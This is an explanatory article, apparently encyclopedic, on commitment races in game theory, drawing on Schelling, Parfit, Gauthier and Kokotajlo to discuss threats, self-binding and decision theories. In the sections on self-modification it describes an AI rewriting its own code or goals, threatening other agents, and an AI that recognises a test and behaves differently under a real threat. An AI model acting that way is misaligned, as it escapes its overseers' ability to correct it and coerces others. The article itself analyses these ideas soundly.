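# Commitment races: how agents that can be threatened come to bind themselves, and what follows when many do

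## Threats, commitments and agents that look only at consequences

In a commitment race, each of several parties gains by binding itself to a course of action before it learns what the others have bound themselves to. All of them then commit too early, and some of the commitments may clash. The idea belongs to game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It builds mainly on the work of the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about house sales, wage talks and military deterrence in the 1950s and argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom of choice.

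The race got its name much later, from *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Daniel Kokotajlo worried about what an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, might irrevocably commit itself to once it could edit its own code. He labelled his claims strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. The reasoning applies to people, firms and states as well as programs, and game theorists call all of them agents or players.

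### One kind of agent

Kokotajlo's argument concerns what he calls a consequentialist, an agent that chooses entirely by the expected consequences of its actions (each possible outcome weighted by its probability) and gives no weight to how its present options came about. This is narrower than the word's usual meaning, which covers a family of moral theories. Suppose a driver finds a clamp on his wheel and a stranger offering to remove it for $50. If the driver is a consequentialist in this sense, needs the car and has no cheaper way to free it, he pays. The fact that the stranger fitted the clamp an hour earlier doesn't affect his decision. Kokotajlo admits that the definition is fuzzy, but he wants it to rule out calling everybody a consequentialist by counting "obeying the moral law" as one more consequence.

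A consequentialist agent chooses a best response, which is the action that gives it the highest payoff when the other agents' actions are taken as fixed. When every player's action is a best response to the others' actions, the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, explains that theorists care so much about this condition because players could not all believe a forecast that failed it, since at least one player who believed the forecast would act differently. But many games have several equilibria, and the players may prefer different ones.

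In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo calls agents that look only at consequences "cowards", because they adapt to whatever incentives others set up, and also "bullies", because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. Both traits come from best-responding, as three small games show.

### Three games

In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff, and the second is driver B's.

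| | B goes straight | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes straight** | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| **A swerves** | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

If B is going to swerve, A does best to go straight and gain 5 instead of 0. If B is going to go straight, A does best to swerve and lose 1 instead of 100. So there is one equilibrium in which A swerves and another in which B does, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would be a fair compromise, worth 2 to each driver on average.

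The loss from a crash is so much larger than the prize that a driver will yield if he has even a little doubt that the other will. If A puts the chance of B going straight at *p*, going straight is worth 5 − 105*p* to A and swerving is worth −*p*. A should swerve once *p* passes 5/104, a little under 5%. If B pulls out his steering wheel and throws it from the window where A can see, A is certain to lose 100 by going straight, so A swerves and B collects 5. In Kokotajlo's telling, the first driver to throw out the wheel wins. But A would have done the same if he had thought of it sooner, because 5 is also more than the 2 he could expect from the coin.

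In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the split, both get nothing. A responder who looks only at consequences will accept one cent because it is better than nothing, so a proposer who knows this offers one cent and keeps $9.99. But if the responder can visibly bind himself, before the proposal, to refuse anything under $9, the proposer has to choose between getting $1 and getting nothing.

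The last game is the closest to blackmail. A threatener demands 20 from a target, which can pay or refuse. If it refuses, the threatener can punish it, in which case the target loses 100 and the threatener loses 10, or do nothing, in which case neither gains or loses anything. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), the text of a 1959 lecture, uses a game with the same choices.

### Why nobody believes a bare threat

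Backward induction, which means working out the last move first, implies that the target should refuse, even though paying 20 is better than losing 100. Once the target has refused, the threatener loses 10 by punishing and nothing by walking away, so a consequentialist walks away. The target can see this in advance, so it refuses. The threatener can see that too, so it has no reason to make the demand.

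The threat fails because it is not credible. The target has no reason to believe that the threatener would carry it out. Ellsberg thought most threats are inherently implausible in this way, because carrying them out would leave the threatener worse off. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, defines a threat as an assertion that the threatener will do something if a certain event occurs, even though he would plainly prefer not to do it then. If he would want to do it anyway, Schelling calls the assertion a warning.

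So a pure consequentialist is bad at both making and resisting threats. In both roles it lacks a commitment, a step that removes or penalises some of its own later options so that others can rely on what it will do. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he had the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. He published it in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, as the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

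Schelling's main example there is the sale of a house. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows it, so the seller won't believe him if he just says he won't pay more than $16,000. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to him. He really would refuse, so the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling also noted that the seller could try to undo this by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet.

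In the threat game, the threatener might sign a contract with an outsider, or hand the matter to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the punishment. If this makes punishment certain after a refusal, the target must pay 20 or lose 100, so its best response is to pay. It would pay even if the demand were 99. For a demand of 20, any probability of punishment above one in five is enough, because a target that expects punishment with probability *q* loses 100*q* on average by refusing. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the payoff structure of ordinary bargaining over gains from trade, since a payment leaves both sides better off than punishment would.

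If the target gives in with probability *r*, the threatener's expected gain from binding itself is 20*r* − 10(1 − *r*), which is positive once *r* exceeds one third. Against a target known for best-responding, *r* is close to 1. Even without ill will, a consequentialist that can commit will therefore threaten another consequentialist whenever it expects no retaliation.

A threatener has to bind itself conditionally. A driver in Chicken can commit unconditionally to going straight, but a threatener that committed to punishing the target regardless of what the target did would gain nothing, because the target would lose 100 either way and might as well keep its 20. Schelling distinguishes an ordinary commitment, which secures the first move, from a threat, which commits the threatener to a reply that it never has to carry out if the threat works.

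Targets can also commit themselves. Schelling mentions that England once punished people severely for buying off the pirates who raided its coast. He also cites the secret ballot, which makes it pointless to intimidate voters because they cannot prove how they voted. In the threat game, if a target has visibly bound itself to refuse, threatening it brings a loss of at least 10, so the threatener does best to leave it alone. But the threatener must see the target's commitment before making its own. If the threatener has already committed, the target's refusal only triggers the punishment, which leaves the threatener at −10 and the target at −100.

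Schelling concluded that being visibly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. He remarked that a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

Commitment is just as useful for keeping promises. Schelling points out that a company benefits from the right to be sued, because without it nobody would lend the company money. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, count commitment among the abilities that AI systems need to cooperate, and warn that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones.

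### When reputation protects the victim

Most people are not at the mercy of whoever threatens them first, partly because they expect to deal with others again. Kokotajlo grants that even a consequentialist won't hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully if it thinks paying will invite much more bullying later. He thinks most ordinary cases are like this because the stakes are low.

The threat game shows how small the loss from refusing must be for the prevention of later demands to make up for it. Refusing a committed threatener leaves the target 80 worse off than paying. If a single refusal ended all later demands of 20, it would be worthwhile if it prevented more than four of them. With a punishment of 10,000, it would have to prevent more than 499. If the target would not survive the punishment, no number of prevented demands would be enough.

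Threateners have reputations too, and in this game they lose less by maintaining them than victims do. A threatener loses 10 by punishing, so he comes out ahead if even one later victim pays him 20. Schelling describes a threatener who supports his threat by pointing to the value of being believed next time. This works only if others learn both what he demanded and what he got, and if he has further dealings where his reputation will matter. A union negotiating with many employers can stake its reputation on each negotiation, but an employer with one plant and one union cannot convincingly do the same.

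Even a long series of dealings may not help a victim whom everyone knows to be a consequentialist. Game theorists study this with the chain-store game, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out for MIT students in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*. An established shop faces possible competitors one after another. Each enters the market or stays out, and after an entry the shop either fights, at a cost to both, or accommodates the newcomer. A target facing a series of committed threateners ranks its outcomes as the shop does: refusing (fighting) is worst, paying (accommodating) is better, and receiving no threat (no entry) is best.

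*Reputation and Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter, works through a version with twenty markets. In the last market, the shop has no later entrants to deter, so it gives way. In the nineteenth, it gains nothing by fighting, because everybody already knows that it will give way in the twentieth. It therefore gives way there too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier market, back to the first. Game theorists call this a paradox. Wolitzky raises a reasonable objection by asking what the next entrant should do if the shop has just fought a hundred in a row.

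The standard solution is to assume that competitors are unsure what kind of agent the shop is. If they think there is even a small chance that it always fights, they stay out until the last few markets, and the number of those markets does not grow with the length of the series. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a much more general result. In their model, a long-lived player faces opponents who each play once but see all earlier play, and there is some prior chance that this player always follows the strategy it would most like to commit to. The more patient the player is, the closer its guaranteed payoff comes to what it would get by committing outright.

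Wolitzky's proof works by counting surprises, and the same method applies to the threat game. A committed threatener stays away if it thinks the chance of refusal is above two thirds. Suppose threateners initially believe there is a 1% chance that the target always refuses. Each time one of them makes a threat and is refused, Bayes' rule multiplies that probability by at least 1.5. Because a probability cannot exceed 1, this can happen at most eleven times. The target would lose 1,100 from eleven punishments, which is less than it would lose by paying 56 threateners 20 each.

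That protects a target with a long future well, but only if other agents are unsure whether the target is a consequentialist. If they can inspect its reasoning, they have no such doubt. Without that doubt, repeated interaction does little to determine the outcome. Under the folk theorem, which Manea states in *Reputation* for a long-lived player facing short-lived ones, a patient player can end up with any payoff above a certain floor, including a poor one. Kokotajlo cites the theorem to support his claim that whoever commits first can dominate even when the players meet repeatedly.

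The guarantee is also weaker against a long-term opponent. Wolitzky explains that it can fail when both sides are equally patient, and that two players who want conflicting commitments, as the drivers in Chicken do, cannot both get their way by building reputations. When others observe a player's conduct imperfectly, the player's reputation can also fade in the long run, because the player repeatedly benefits from departing from it.

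Kokotajlo doubts that reputation would restrain AGI as well as it restrains people. The threats could be more devastating, some threateners could be harder to retaliate against, and a system might not believe it is surrounded by powerful agents that would exploit any sign of weakness.

An agent known to look only at consequences will give in to a credible threat, and will make such threats itself when it expects to benefit. Reputation may not protect it when a single loss is large enough or when others can see how it reasons. It can still protect itself by committing before the threat arrives, but every other agent has the same reason to commit early.

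## Why an exploitable agent would bind or rewrite itself

An agent known to give in to threats could expect to face fewer of them if it changed its response and showed others that it had. The argument that it would do so has four premises:

1. Other agents can predict how it would respond to a threat.
2. They threaten it only when they expect to gain.
3. It can foresee this before any particular threat arrives.
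4. It can change how it will respond, and others can verify the change before they decide whether to threaten it.

If all this is true, a policy of refusing has better expected consequences than a policy of giving in. A consequentialist agent also judges changes to itself by their expected consequences, so by its own standard it should become an agent that refuses. This is usually called self-modification, which includes changing its own decision rule or goals and choosing those of a successor.

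In the threat game, a target that best-responds gives up 20 to avoid losing 100. A target that has verifiably bound itself to refuse loses nothing, as long as threateners respond to incentives and so leave it alone. Binding itself therefore saves the target up to 20 for every threat it would otherwise have faced.

Threateners have a similar reason to rewrite themselves. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (2001) observes that a person could benefit from being disposed both to fulfil his own threats and to ignore other people's.

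### Where the premises can fail

The predictions don't have to be perfect, since a threatener in this game stays away once he thinks refusal is more than two-thirds likely. David Gauthier, a philosopher who argued that it is rational to keep promises even when breaking them would leave you better off, thought people were "translucent" enough for this kind of reasoning, meaning that they can sometimes hide their intentions, but not reliably.

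Even if software is easier to read than people, two programs that can read each other's code cannot always predict each other. Gibbard (1992), in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian girls' game in which both players clap and jump. One robot tries to land on the same foot as the other, and the other tries to prevent this. Each can see the other's program. If both could predict in time, the first would always match and the second would always avoid a match, which is impossible. So at least one of them lacks the reasoning power to predict the other before it has to jump. The argument for self-modification requires only that the threatener can predict the target. But a target too complex for its threateners to predict may be unable to convince them that it will refuse.

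Some threateners will not respond to incentives. They may have committed already, misjudge the target or be reckless. Suppose that every threatener would threaten a best-responder, and that a fraction *e* of them would also threaten a known refuser. The refuser then loses 100*e* per encounter on average, and the best-responder loses 20, so refusing is better only if *e* is below one in five. If the punishment were 10,000 instead of 100, *e* would have to be below one in 500. An agent facing a very severe punishment therefore needs to be much more confident that few threateners would threaten a known refuser.

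The agent also has to think about threats before it meets one, because rewriting itself after a threatener has committed would come too late.

An agent also cannot skip the verification and reason as if it had moved first. A driver in Chicken might tell himself that he and the other driver are both rational, so the other will have foreseen whatever he concludes. Gibbard accepts the thought "if I am going to drive straight, he expects me to," but rejects the step from there to "if I were to drive straight, he would expect it and swerve." A driver who takes that step compares his options by assuming the other driver will make the best reply to each. Going straight against someone who swerves gives him 5, and swerving against someone who goes straight gives him −1, so he goes straight. If the other driver reasons the same way, both go straight and lose 100.

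### Predictions made before the change

What the agent would change itself into depends on what it counts as a consequence of its act. A causal decision theorist counts only what the act causes, while an evidential decision theorist also counts what the act is evidence for. They choose differently in Newcomb's problem, where you can take either one box or that box and a second, which always holds $1,000. Before you choose, a nearly perfect predictor puts $1 million in the first box if she expects you to take only that box, and nothing if she expects you to take both. The causal theorist takes both, because the choice can no longer change what the boxes contain. The evidential theorist takes only the first, because people who do so usually find the million.

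A causal theorist who could bind herself before the prediction would bind herself to take one box, since this would cause the predictor to put the money in. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) describes a case where the prediction was made before the agent was born. Nothing she does can affect it, so even if she can bind herself, she takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The same thing happens with threats. Suppose a threatener copies an agent's code on Monday, sees that the agent would pay, and commits to threatening it. On Tuesday the agent can rewrite itself. If it follows causal decision theory, it will make itself refuse anyone who inspects its code from Tuesday on, because the new code will affect whether they threaten it. But it will still pay the threatener who copied it on Monday, because refusing him would cost 100 instead of 20 and could not undo his commitment. Anyone who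 copied the code early enough can therefore still extort the agent, which gives threateners a reason to inspect agents early.

An agent could avoid this gap by being updateless, which means following whatever policy looked best from its starting beliefs. But a causal decision theorist would not choose to become updateless in every respect, because it judges on Tuesday that the exception for old copies saves it 80.

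### Plans that look good only beforehand

The threat game is one of many situations in which an agent wants to make a plan that it will later want to drop. In a standard example, Parfit's hitchhiker, a man is dying of thirst in a desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. He has no money on him, and once they are in town she cannot make him pay.

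In the desert, the man would gladly agree to pay $1,000 for his life. In town he is already safe, and paying gets him nothing more. Economists would say that he endorses paying ex ante (before he learns which situation he is in) and rejects it ex post (afterwards). If he chooses only by the consequences still ahead of him, he won't pay. The driver can see this, so she leaves him in the desert.

This matters even if she isn't an especially good judge of character. Suppose he values his life at $1 million, and she predicts correctly with probability *p* whether or not he is disposed to pay. A man disposed to pay expects *p* × $999,000. A man disposed not to pay survives only if she misjudges him, so he expects (1 − *p*) × $1 million. Being disposed to pay is better when *p* is above about 50.03%.

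In the counterfactual mugging, a common puzzle in writing on AI and decision theory, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, provided he predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100). After the coin has landed heads, paying loses you $100. Committing still has the higher expected value with a less reliable predictor, as long as he is right more than 55% of the time.

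The hitchhiker who pays has already received what he is paying for, while the person who pays after heads has received nothing and never will. She accepts the loss because her policy would have benefited her if the coin had landed tails. An agent that refuses a threat is in the same position when its refusal doesn't deter the person making the threat. It loses 100 when paying would have cost 20, and the benefit of its policy comes from the cases where no threat was made.

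### Planning around your later self

Philosophers distinguish two ways of dealing with a later self who won't follow the plan. The first is sophisticated choice, which applies backward induction to oneself. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do at each later point and picks the best plan he will actually carry out. The sophisticated hitchhiker knows he won't pay in town, so he doesn't count on his promise. He looks for a way to bind himself, such as handing over the deed to his car, and if he finds none he dies in the desert.

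A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best at the outset and sticks to it. The idea comes mainly from the philosopher Edward McClennen. In *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, Andreou defines resoluteness as a willingness to follow a plan even when it conflicts with one's preferences at the time of acting. She says the arguments for resoluteness suggest that spending resources on devices that penalise or remove one's own options may be needlessly roundabout. If a rational agent can simply resolve and follow through, only irrationally irresolute agents need such devices. She adds that suitable devices may be hard to find, and that people put off setting them up just as they put off other things.

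That helps a person whose opponent is his own later self. An agent that wants to deter threats must also make the threatener believe in its resolution, which the threatener cannot see. A device that has drawbacks may still be worth having if it is easier to see than a resolution.

Meacham shows why an agent that always acts as standard decision theory requires can't rely on resolve. He separates two meanings of binding. An agent might have extra acts, each of which takes it straight to the outcome of some course of action, or it might have extra willpower. Willpower doesn't help this agent, because it would follow a plan that agrees with the theory anyway, and it can't follow one that conflicts with the theory and still be an agent that always obeys it. So a strict best-responder that wants the benefits of refusing has to remove its option of paying or stop being a best-responder.

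### Asking a decision theory about itself

In 1982 the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision method is itself a decision problem, so a decision theory can be applied to it. A theory is self-recommending if it permits an agent who uses it to choose among decision theories to pick that same theory, and self-undermining otherwise.

Meacham makes this precise with what he calls a comprehensive strategy, a function that assigns an act to every decision problem an agent could face. For a given set of beliefs and values, a theory is self-recommending if the strategies its followers carry out are among those it ranks highest. He excludes agents who expect to forget things, change their values or fail to follow the theory, since any theory might rank its followers' strategies badly then.

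Even so, both standard theories fail in some cases. Meacham's example for the evidential theory is a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. The evidential theorist sees what is in them, has nothing left to learn from her choice and takes both. The predictor expects this, so she usually gets $1,000, whereas someone who takes only the first box whatever she sees usually gets $1 million. His example for the causal theory is a story in which Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the one before. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. A rule of stopping after a hundred pieces would have given her nearly the whole apple and no penalty.

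Both theories become self-recommending if agents can bind themselves in advance. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne concluded that such cases show only that the ability to bind oneself is useful, and do not count against standard decision theory. Meacham rejects this defence. The disagreement matters less to an AI that can rewrite itself, because on either view it should use that ability.

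Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, goes further and claims that no self-undermining theory can be correct. He argues that a correct theory permits exactly the rationally permissible options, and that it could hardly be irrational for an ideal agent to use it. He finds that expected utility theory does not undermine itself, but that a well-known theory that gives extra weight to risk does, as do nearly all the theories he examines for agents without precise probabilities. Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek, in *Choosing How to Choose*, also conclude that theories accommodating risk undermine themselves under some kinds of uncertainty about which decisions the agent will face.

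Expected utility theory passes in a setting that excludes threats. Pettigrew assumes that the state of the world doesn't depend on which option the agent picks, and his agent's choice of theory doesn't affect which problems it meets. In the threat game, the target's decision rule determines whether anyone threatens the target. Pettigrew asks how it could be irrational to use a theory whose verdicts are all correct, and one answer is that other agents might punish you for using it.

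### Is it rational to do what a useful disposition requires?

Suppose an agent has sensibly made itself refuse threats, and someone threatens it anyway. Is it rational to refuse and take the punishment?

Gauthier's theory of constrained maximisation bears on this because it concerns keeping promises. His examples are Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which each party does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. As Stephen Darwall summarises the theory, a person should keep a mutually beneficial agreement in such a case and maximise his own utility in every other situation. Gauthier argued that others would shut out anyone who meant to break promises whenever doing so benefited them. He concluded that being trustworthy is in our interests, and that it is therefore rational to keep a promise even when it has become a burden. He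 meant this as the correct theory of rational conduct, not just as a useful thing to believe.

Parfit accepts that it can be rational to acquire such a disposition, but denies that acting on it must then be rational too. He tests Gauthier's view with a case in which you and I are on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. You regularly threaten to set off a bomb, hoping to make me your slave, so I make myself into someone who ignores threats. This is a reasonable gamble. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it is rational for me to refuse, though I know that refusing will kill us both.

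Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, but he later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replied with a case in which ignoring threats had once saved the agent's life. The disposition has then been good for the agent overall, so the revised view again requires him to die rather than give up a coconut. Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so giving in would no longer mean slavery, which makes the requirement harder to accept.

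The obvious fix is to require that the disposition be in my interests when I act on it. That lets me avoid the explosion, but it also undermines the argument about promises, since being trustworthy may be good for me when I make a promise and bad for me when I have to keep it. It seems to me hard to avoid Parfit's point that a commitment has usually stopped being useful by the time keeping it does harm.

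Parfit's best-known case, which he takes from Schelling and uses in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is an armed robbery. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a while, then tells the robber, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them" (quoted in the 2005 blog post *Rational Irrationality*). Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has no reason to carry them out.

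Parfit says it was rational for the man to take the drug but irrational to act as he does under its influence. Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour convinces the robber, so it benefits the man and is rational on any view. Parfit then changed the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, and the behaviour no longer convinces anyone of anything. When the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, he loses them and gains nothing. On Gauthier's view this is still rational, because it comes from a disposition that was good to have.

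In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier gave up part of his earlier position. He still held that keeping an assurance is rational, but no longer that carrying out a failed threat is. His test compares how an agent fares by carrying out its plan with how it would have fared had it never adopted the plan. The hitchhiker passes because he is alive and $1,000 poorer, when he would otherwise be dead. A threatener whose target has refused fails because punishing leaves him at −10, when he could have stayed at 0. A target that bound itself to refuse but is threatened anyway also fails, at least if this is the only threat it would ever have met. It is about to lose 100, and would have lost only 20 without its policy.

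Nuclear deterrence raises the same problem for governments. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes a view that became influential in the 1950s: using nuclear weapons in a full-scale exchange would be suicidal and irrational, but seriously threatening to use them could be entirely rational. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention to retaliate even though retaliating would be wrong. He also thought a rational and good person might be unable to form that intention without first corrupting himself.

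Kavka's toxin puzzle isolates the difficulty. A billionaire will pay you $1 million if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You get the money before the afternoon, whether or not you then drink. You may not use bets, hypnosis or other outside devices. The money is an excellent reason to form the intention, but you know tonight that once you have it you will have no reason to drink, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

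Parfit and Gauthier disagree only about whether acts that result from a useful disposition are rational, and the case for self-modification doesn't depend on who is right. Parfit points out that the ordinary theory of self-interest also implies that we should acquire useful dispositions if we can. The dispute does affect how an agent could make the change. Gauthier thought that people who believed retaliation was irrational would be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Parfit thought they might manage it by indirect means, such as drugs or hypnosis, with some drawbacks. A program that can edit its own code could install the response directly, whether or not it believed the response was rational.

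### Ways for an AI to bind itself

The most direct method is for the agent to rewrite its own code so that it no longer gives in to threats. To verify this, a threatener has to establish what the new code does, that the agent is actually running it, and that the agent can't change it back. Cryptography helps with the second of these. A short fingerprint computed from a file shows whether two copies are identical, and some chips can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, but neither shows how the software will behave.

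A rule of a few lines is easy to read, but a neural network is not, because it consists of billions of numbers set by training. The legal scholar Peter Salib wrote in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that nobody then knew how to determine which intermediate goals a given system had learned. A threatener could instead run a copy of the system and threaten it many times, but a system that recognised the test could refuse there and still give in to a real threat. Even if the copy responded as it would to a real threat, the threatener would learn nothing about how other copies would respond, or about an operator who might step in and meet the demand.

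The agent could also build a successor with fixed instructions and hand over the decision. If the successor is a simple program that controls the only account the agent could pay from, and it rejects every demand, the agent's own willingness to pay no longer matters. Others would need to check the program and confirm that the agent has no other funds and no way to override it. This is easier than checking a whole mind, but the arrangement protects only what the agent has handed over.

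An agent could also publish the program that will make its decisions, so that others can read it before they choose. Readers still have to know that the agent will run that program and no other, and they need enough time and reasoning power to work out what the program will do. No general method can determine this for every possible program, so an agent that wants to be believed has a reason to keep its program simple.

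Smart contracts, which are enforced by software, let an agent stake money without relying on a court. The agent deposits a sum with a program on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can alter, and the program keeps the deposit if the agent breaks its commitment. Schelling's house buyer had to worry that the seller would pay the third party to release the buyer from his bet. That can't happen if nobody has the power to release the deposit.

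In the threat game, suppose the target posts a deposit that it forfeits if it pays. It would then lose 20 plus the deposit by paying and 100 by refusing, so the deposit must be more than 80 to make refusing the better choice. A threatener who posts a deposit that he forfeits if he fails to punish a refusal needs only a little over 10, because he loses 10 by punishing. If the punishment took 10,000 from the target instead of 100, the target would need a deposit of more than 9,980, while the threatener's could stay the same. Backing a threat therefore takes a smaller deposit than backing a refusal whenever the punishment hurts the target much more than it hurts the threatener.

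Other parties can read such a contract and confirm that the deposit is there. But the program can respond only to events on the blockchain or to reports that someone feeds into it. So a threatener could ask for cash or a favour, and the target could comply without losing its deposit. The threatener has a similar problem if the punishment happens where the program can't detect it.

### Why an agent might hesitate

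Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would often have good reason not to, because a more capable successor might pursue goals that conflict with its own. People face the same risk from more capable AI. He imagines an AI that maximises its own production of paper clips and builds a more capable system with a copy of its objective. If the copied objective counts only the clips that the new system makes, the first AI has created a stronger competitor for the same steel. Salib thinks that editing its own code would not solve this problem, because the AI would still have to make sure that the altered system pursued its original goals.

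Salib's argument depends on the order in which an AI gains certain abilities. If it can improve itself before it can recognise the danger, it might go ahead. It would also have less to fear if it had already learned how to keep an improved version's goals fixed. Salib thinks an AI is more likely to recognise the danger before it can improve itself, and to be able to improve itself before it can keep those goals fixed, since roughly human-level intelligence seems enough to see the risk but has not yet been enough to remove it.

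Salib writes about gains in general capability, and a rule against giving in to threats need not make an agent more capable. Adding such a rule as a separate, readable check would be less risky for the agent than retraining its whole network. Retraining could also change how it responds to ordinary requests, and the agent might not discover this until afterward. The altered version might then see no reason to reverse the change.

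Even a rule that works as intended can become disastrous when circumstances change, as it did for Parfit's islander when the rescue party landed. The agent could give its rule an expiry date or let itself revoke the rule in an emergency, but a threatener who knew this could wait for that date or create an emergency.

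## Telling a threat from an offer, a warning or a price

An agent with a rule against giving in to threats needs a test for what counts as one. If the test is too broad, the agent will ignore a letter from the bank saying it will foreclose unless the mortgage is paid, and will lose its house. If the test is too narrow, threateners will shape their demands to get past it.

A threat and an offer can have the same payoffs for complying and refusing, so those payoffs can't distinguish them. In the threat game, a target facing a committed threatener can pay 20 or lose 100. So can a patient who needs a drug that costs 20 and would suffer harm worth 100 without it. The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a robber and a drug company could both propose "your money or your life". The difference is that the target would have lost nothing if the threatener had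 never appeared, while the patient would have lost 100 if the drug company had never appeared.

*Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a forum post on decision theory, starts by distinguishing blackmail from trade. A blackmailer gives you two options that are both worse for you than the default, one of which is better for him. If the options are better for you than the default, the other person is offering a trade. The post also asks why the default should matter once somebody has made the demand, since the default is then no longer available. One answer is that a known policy of refusing affects whether anyone makes the demand.

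The post uses "blackmail" for all extortion, meaning any attempt to get something out of people by threatening them. Some commenters wanted to reserve the word for extortion by threatening to reveal damaging information.

### Four tests

The philosopher Robert Nozick began the modern debate with his essay "Coercion" (1969). On his baseline test, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than you would be in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". That phrase can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen.

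The legal scholar Einer Elhauge, in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings* (2016), distinguishes threats from warnings by what the speaker would have done if he could not have made any threat. If he would have done the harm anyway, he is giving a warning; otherwise, the threat is contrived.

People discussing decision theory online often call something a threat only if carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off than if he had never made it. This is close to Schelling's definition, in which a threatener would prefer not to do what he threatens.

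One way to identify a threat, which might be called the aversion test, is to ask whether the other person would still do it if you didn't mind. A builder who chooses a route through your house because it is the cheapest isn't threatening you, but one who chooses it only because you would hate it is. Readers of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attribute a similar test to him. In academic philosophy, Grant Lamond similarly defines coercion partly by an intention to set back the victim's interests, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion.

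The table shows which cases count as threats under each test, assuming that the landlord could easily find another tenant, the food seller has plenty to spare and no other customers, and having nothing is the usual state in the Ultimatum game. "Disputed" means that the answer depends on what the parties owe each other.

| Case | Worse than usual | Worse than it ought to be | Contrived | Costly to carry out | Done because the victim minds |
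|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction for unpaid rent | no | no | no | no | no |
| Prison for unpaid taxes | no | disputed | yes | yes | yes |
| A strike for higher pay | yes | disputed | yes | yes | yes |
| Offering $1 out of $10 | no | disputed | yes | yes | no |
| Rejecting that $1 | no | disputed | yes | yes | yes |
| Food sold dear to the starving | no | disputed | yes | yes | no |
| Harm by an agent that altered itself to enjoy it | no, once it is routine | yes | yes | no | yes |

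### Which baseline?

Nozick saw that his two baselines could give different results. In his best-known case, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the proposal counts as a threat.

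Michael Gorr replied that if the recipient's preferences matter when the baselines disagree, they should also matter when the baselines agree. But then a power company that cuts off customers who don't pay would be threatening them, since they would prefer free electricity.

Comparing a proposal with what usually happens is also a poor way to tell a threat from an offer when prices change. The course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he is making them a worse offer, not threatening them.

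Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the standard account, compares the outcome with what the recipient ought to have, which he often takes to mean what the recipient has a right to. This test gives the right answer about the slave, but applying it to most of the cases in the table requires first deciding what is fair. Charging the starving for food is a threat if the shopkeeper ought to feed them for free, but an offer, even at a very high price, if he has no such duty. Agents with different ideas of fairness will therefore disagree about which proposals are threats.

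Blackmail is hard to classify even when everybody agrees about what is right. Kiener's *Coercion* gives the example of someone who threatens to report your crimes to the police unless you enrol in a clinical trial. You have no right to have your crimes kept secret, so being reported would leave you no worse off than you ought to be. Some theorists add that a proposal is also illegitimate if it unduly connects a permissible act to a demand, but an agent then needs a test for "unduly".

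### What would have happened anyway

Elhauge's test requires only a prediction, not a moral judgement. He defends it by arguing that silencing a warning helps nobody. If a landlord would evict a tenant who doesn't pay, forbidding the landlord to say so deprives the tenant of the chance to pay and stay. If the threat is contrived, forbidding it prevents the harm.

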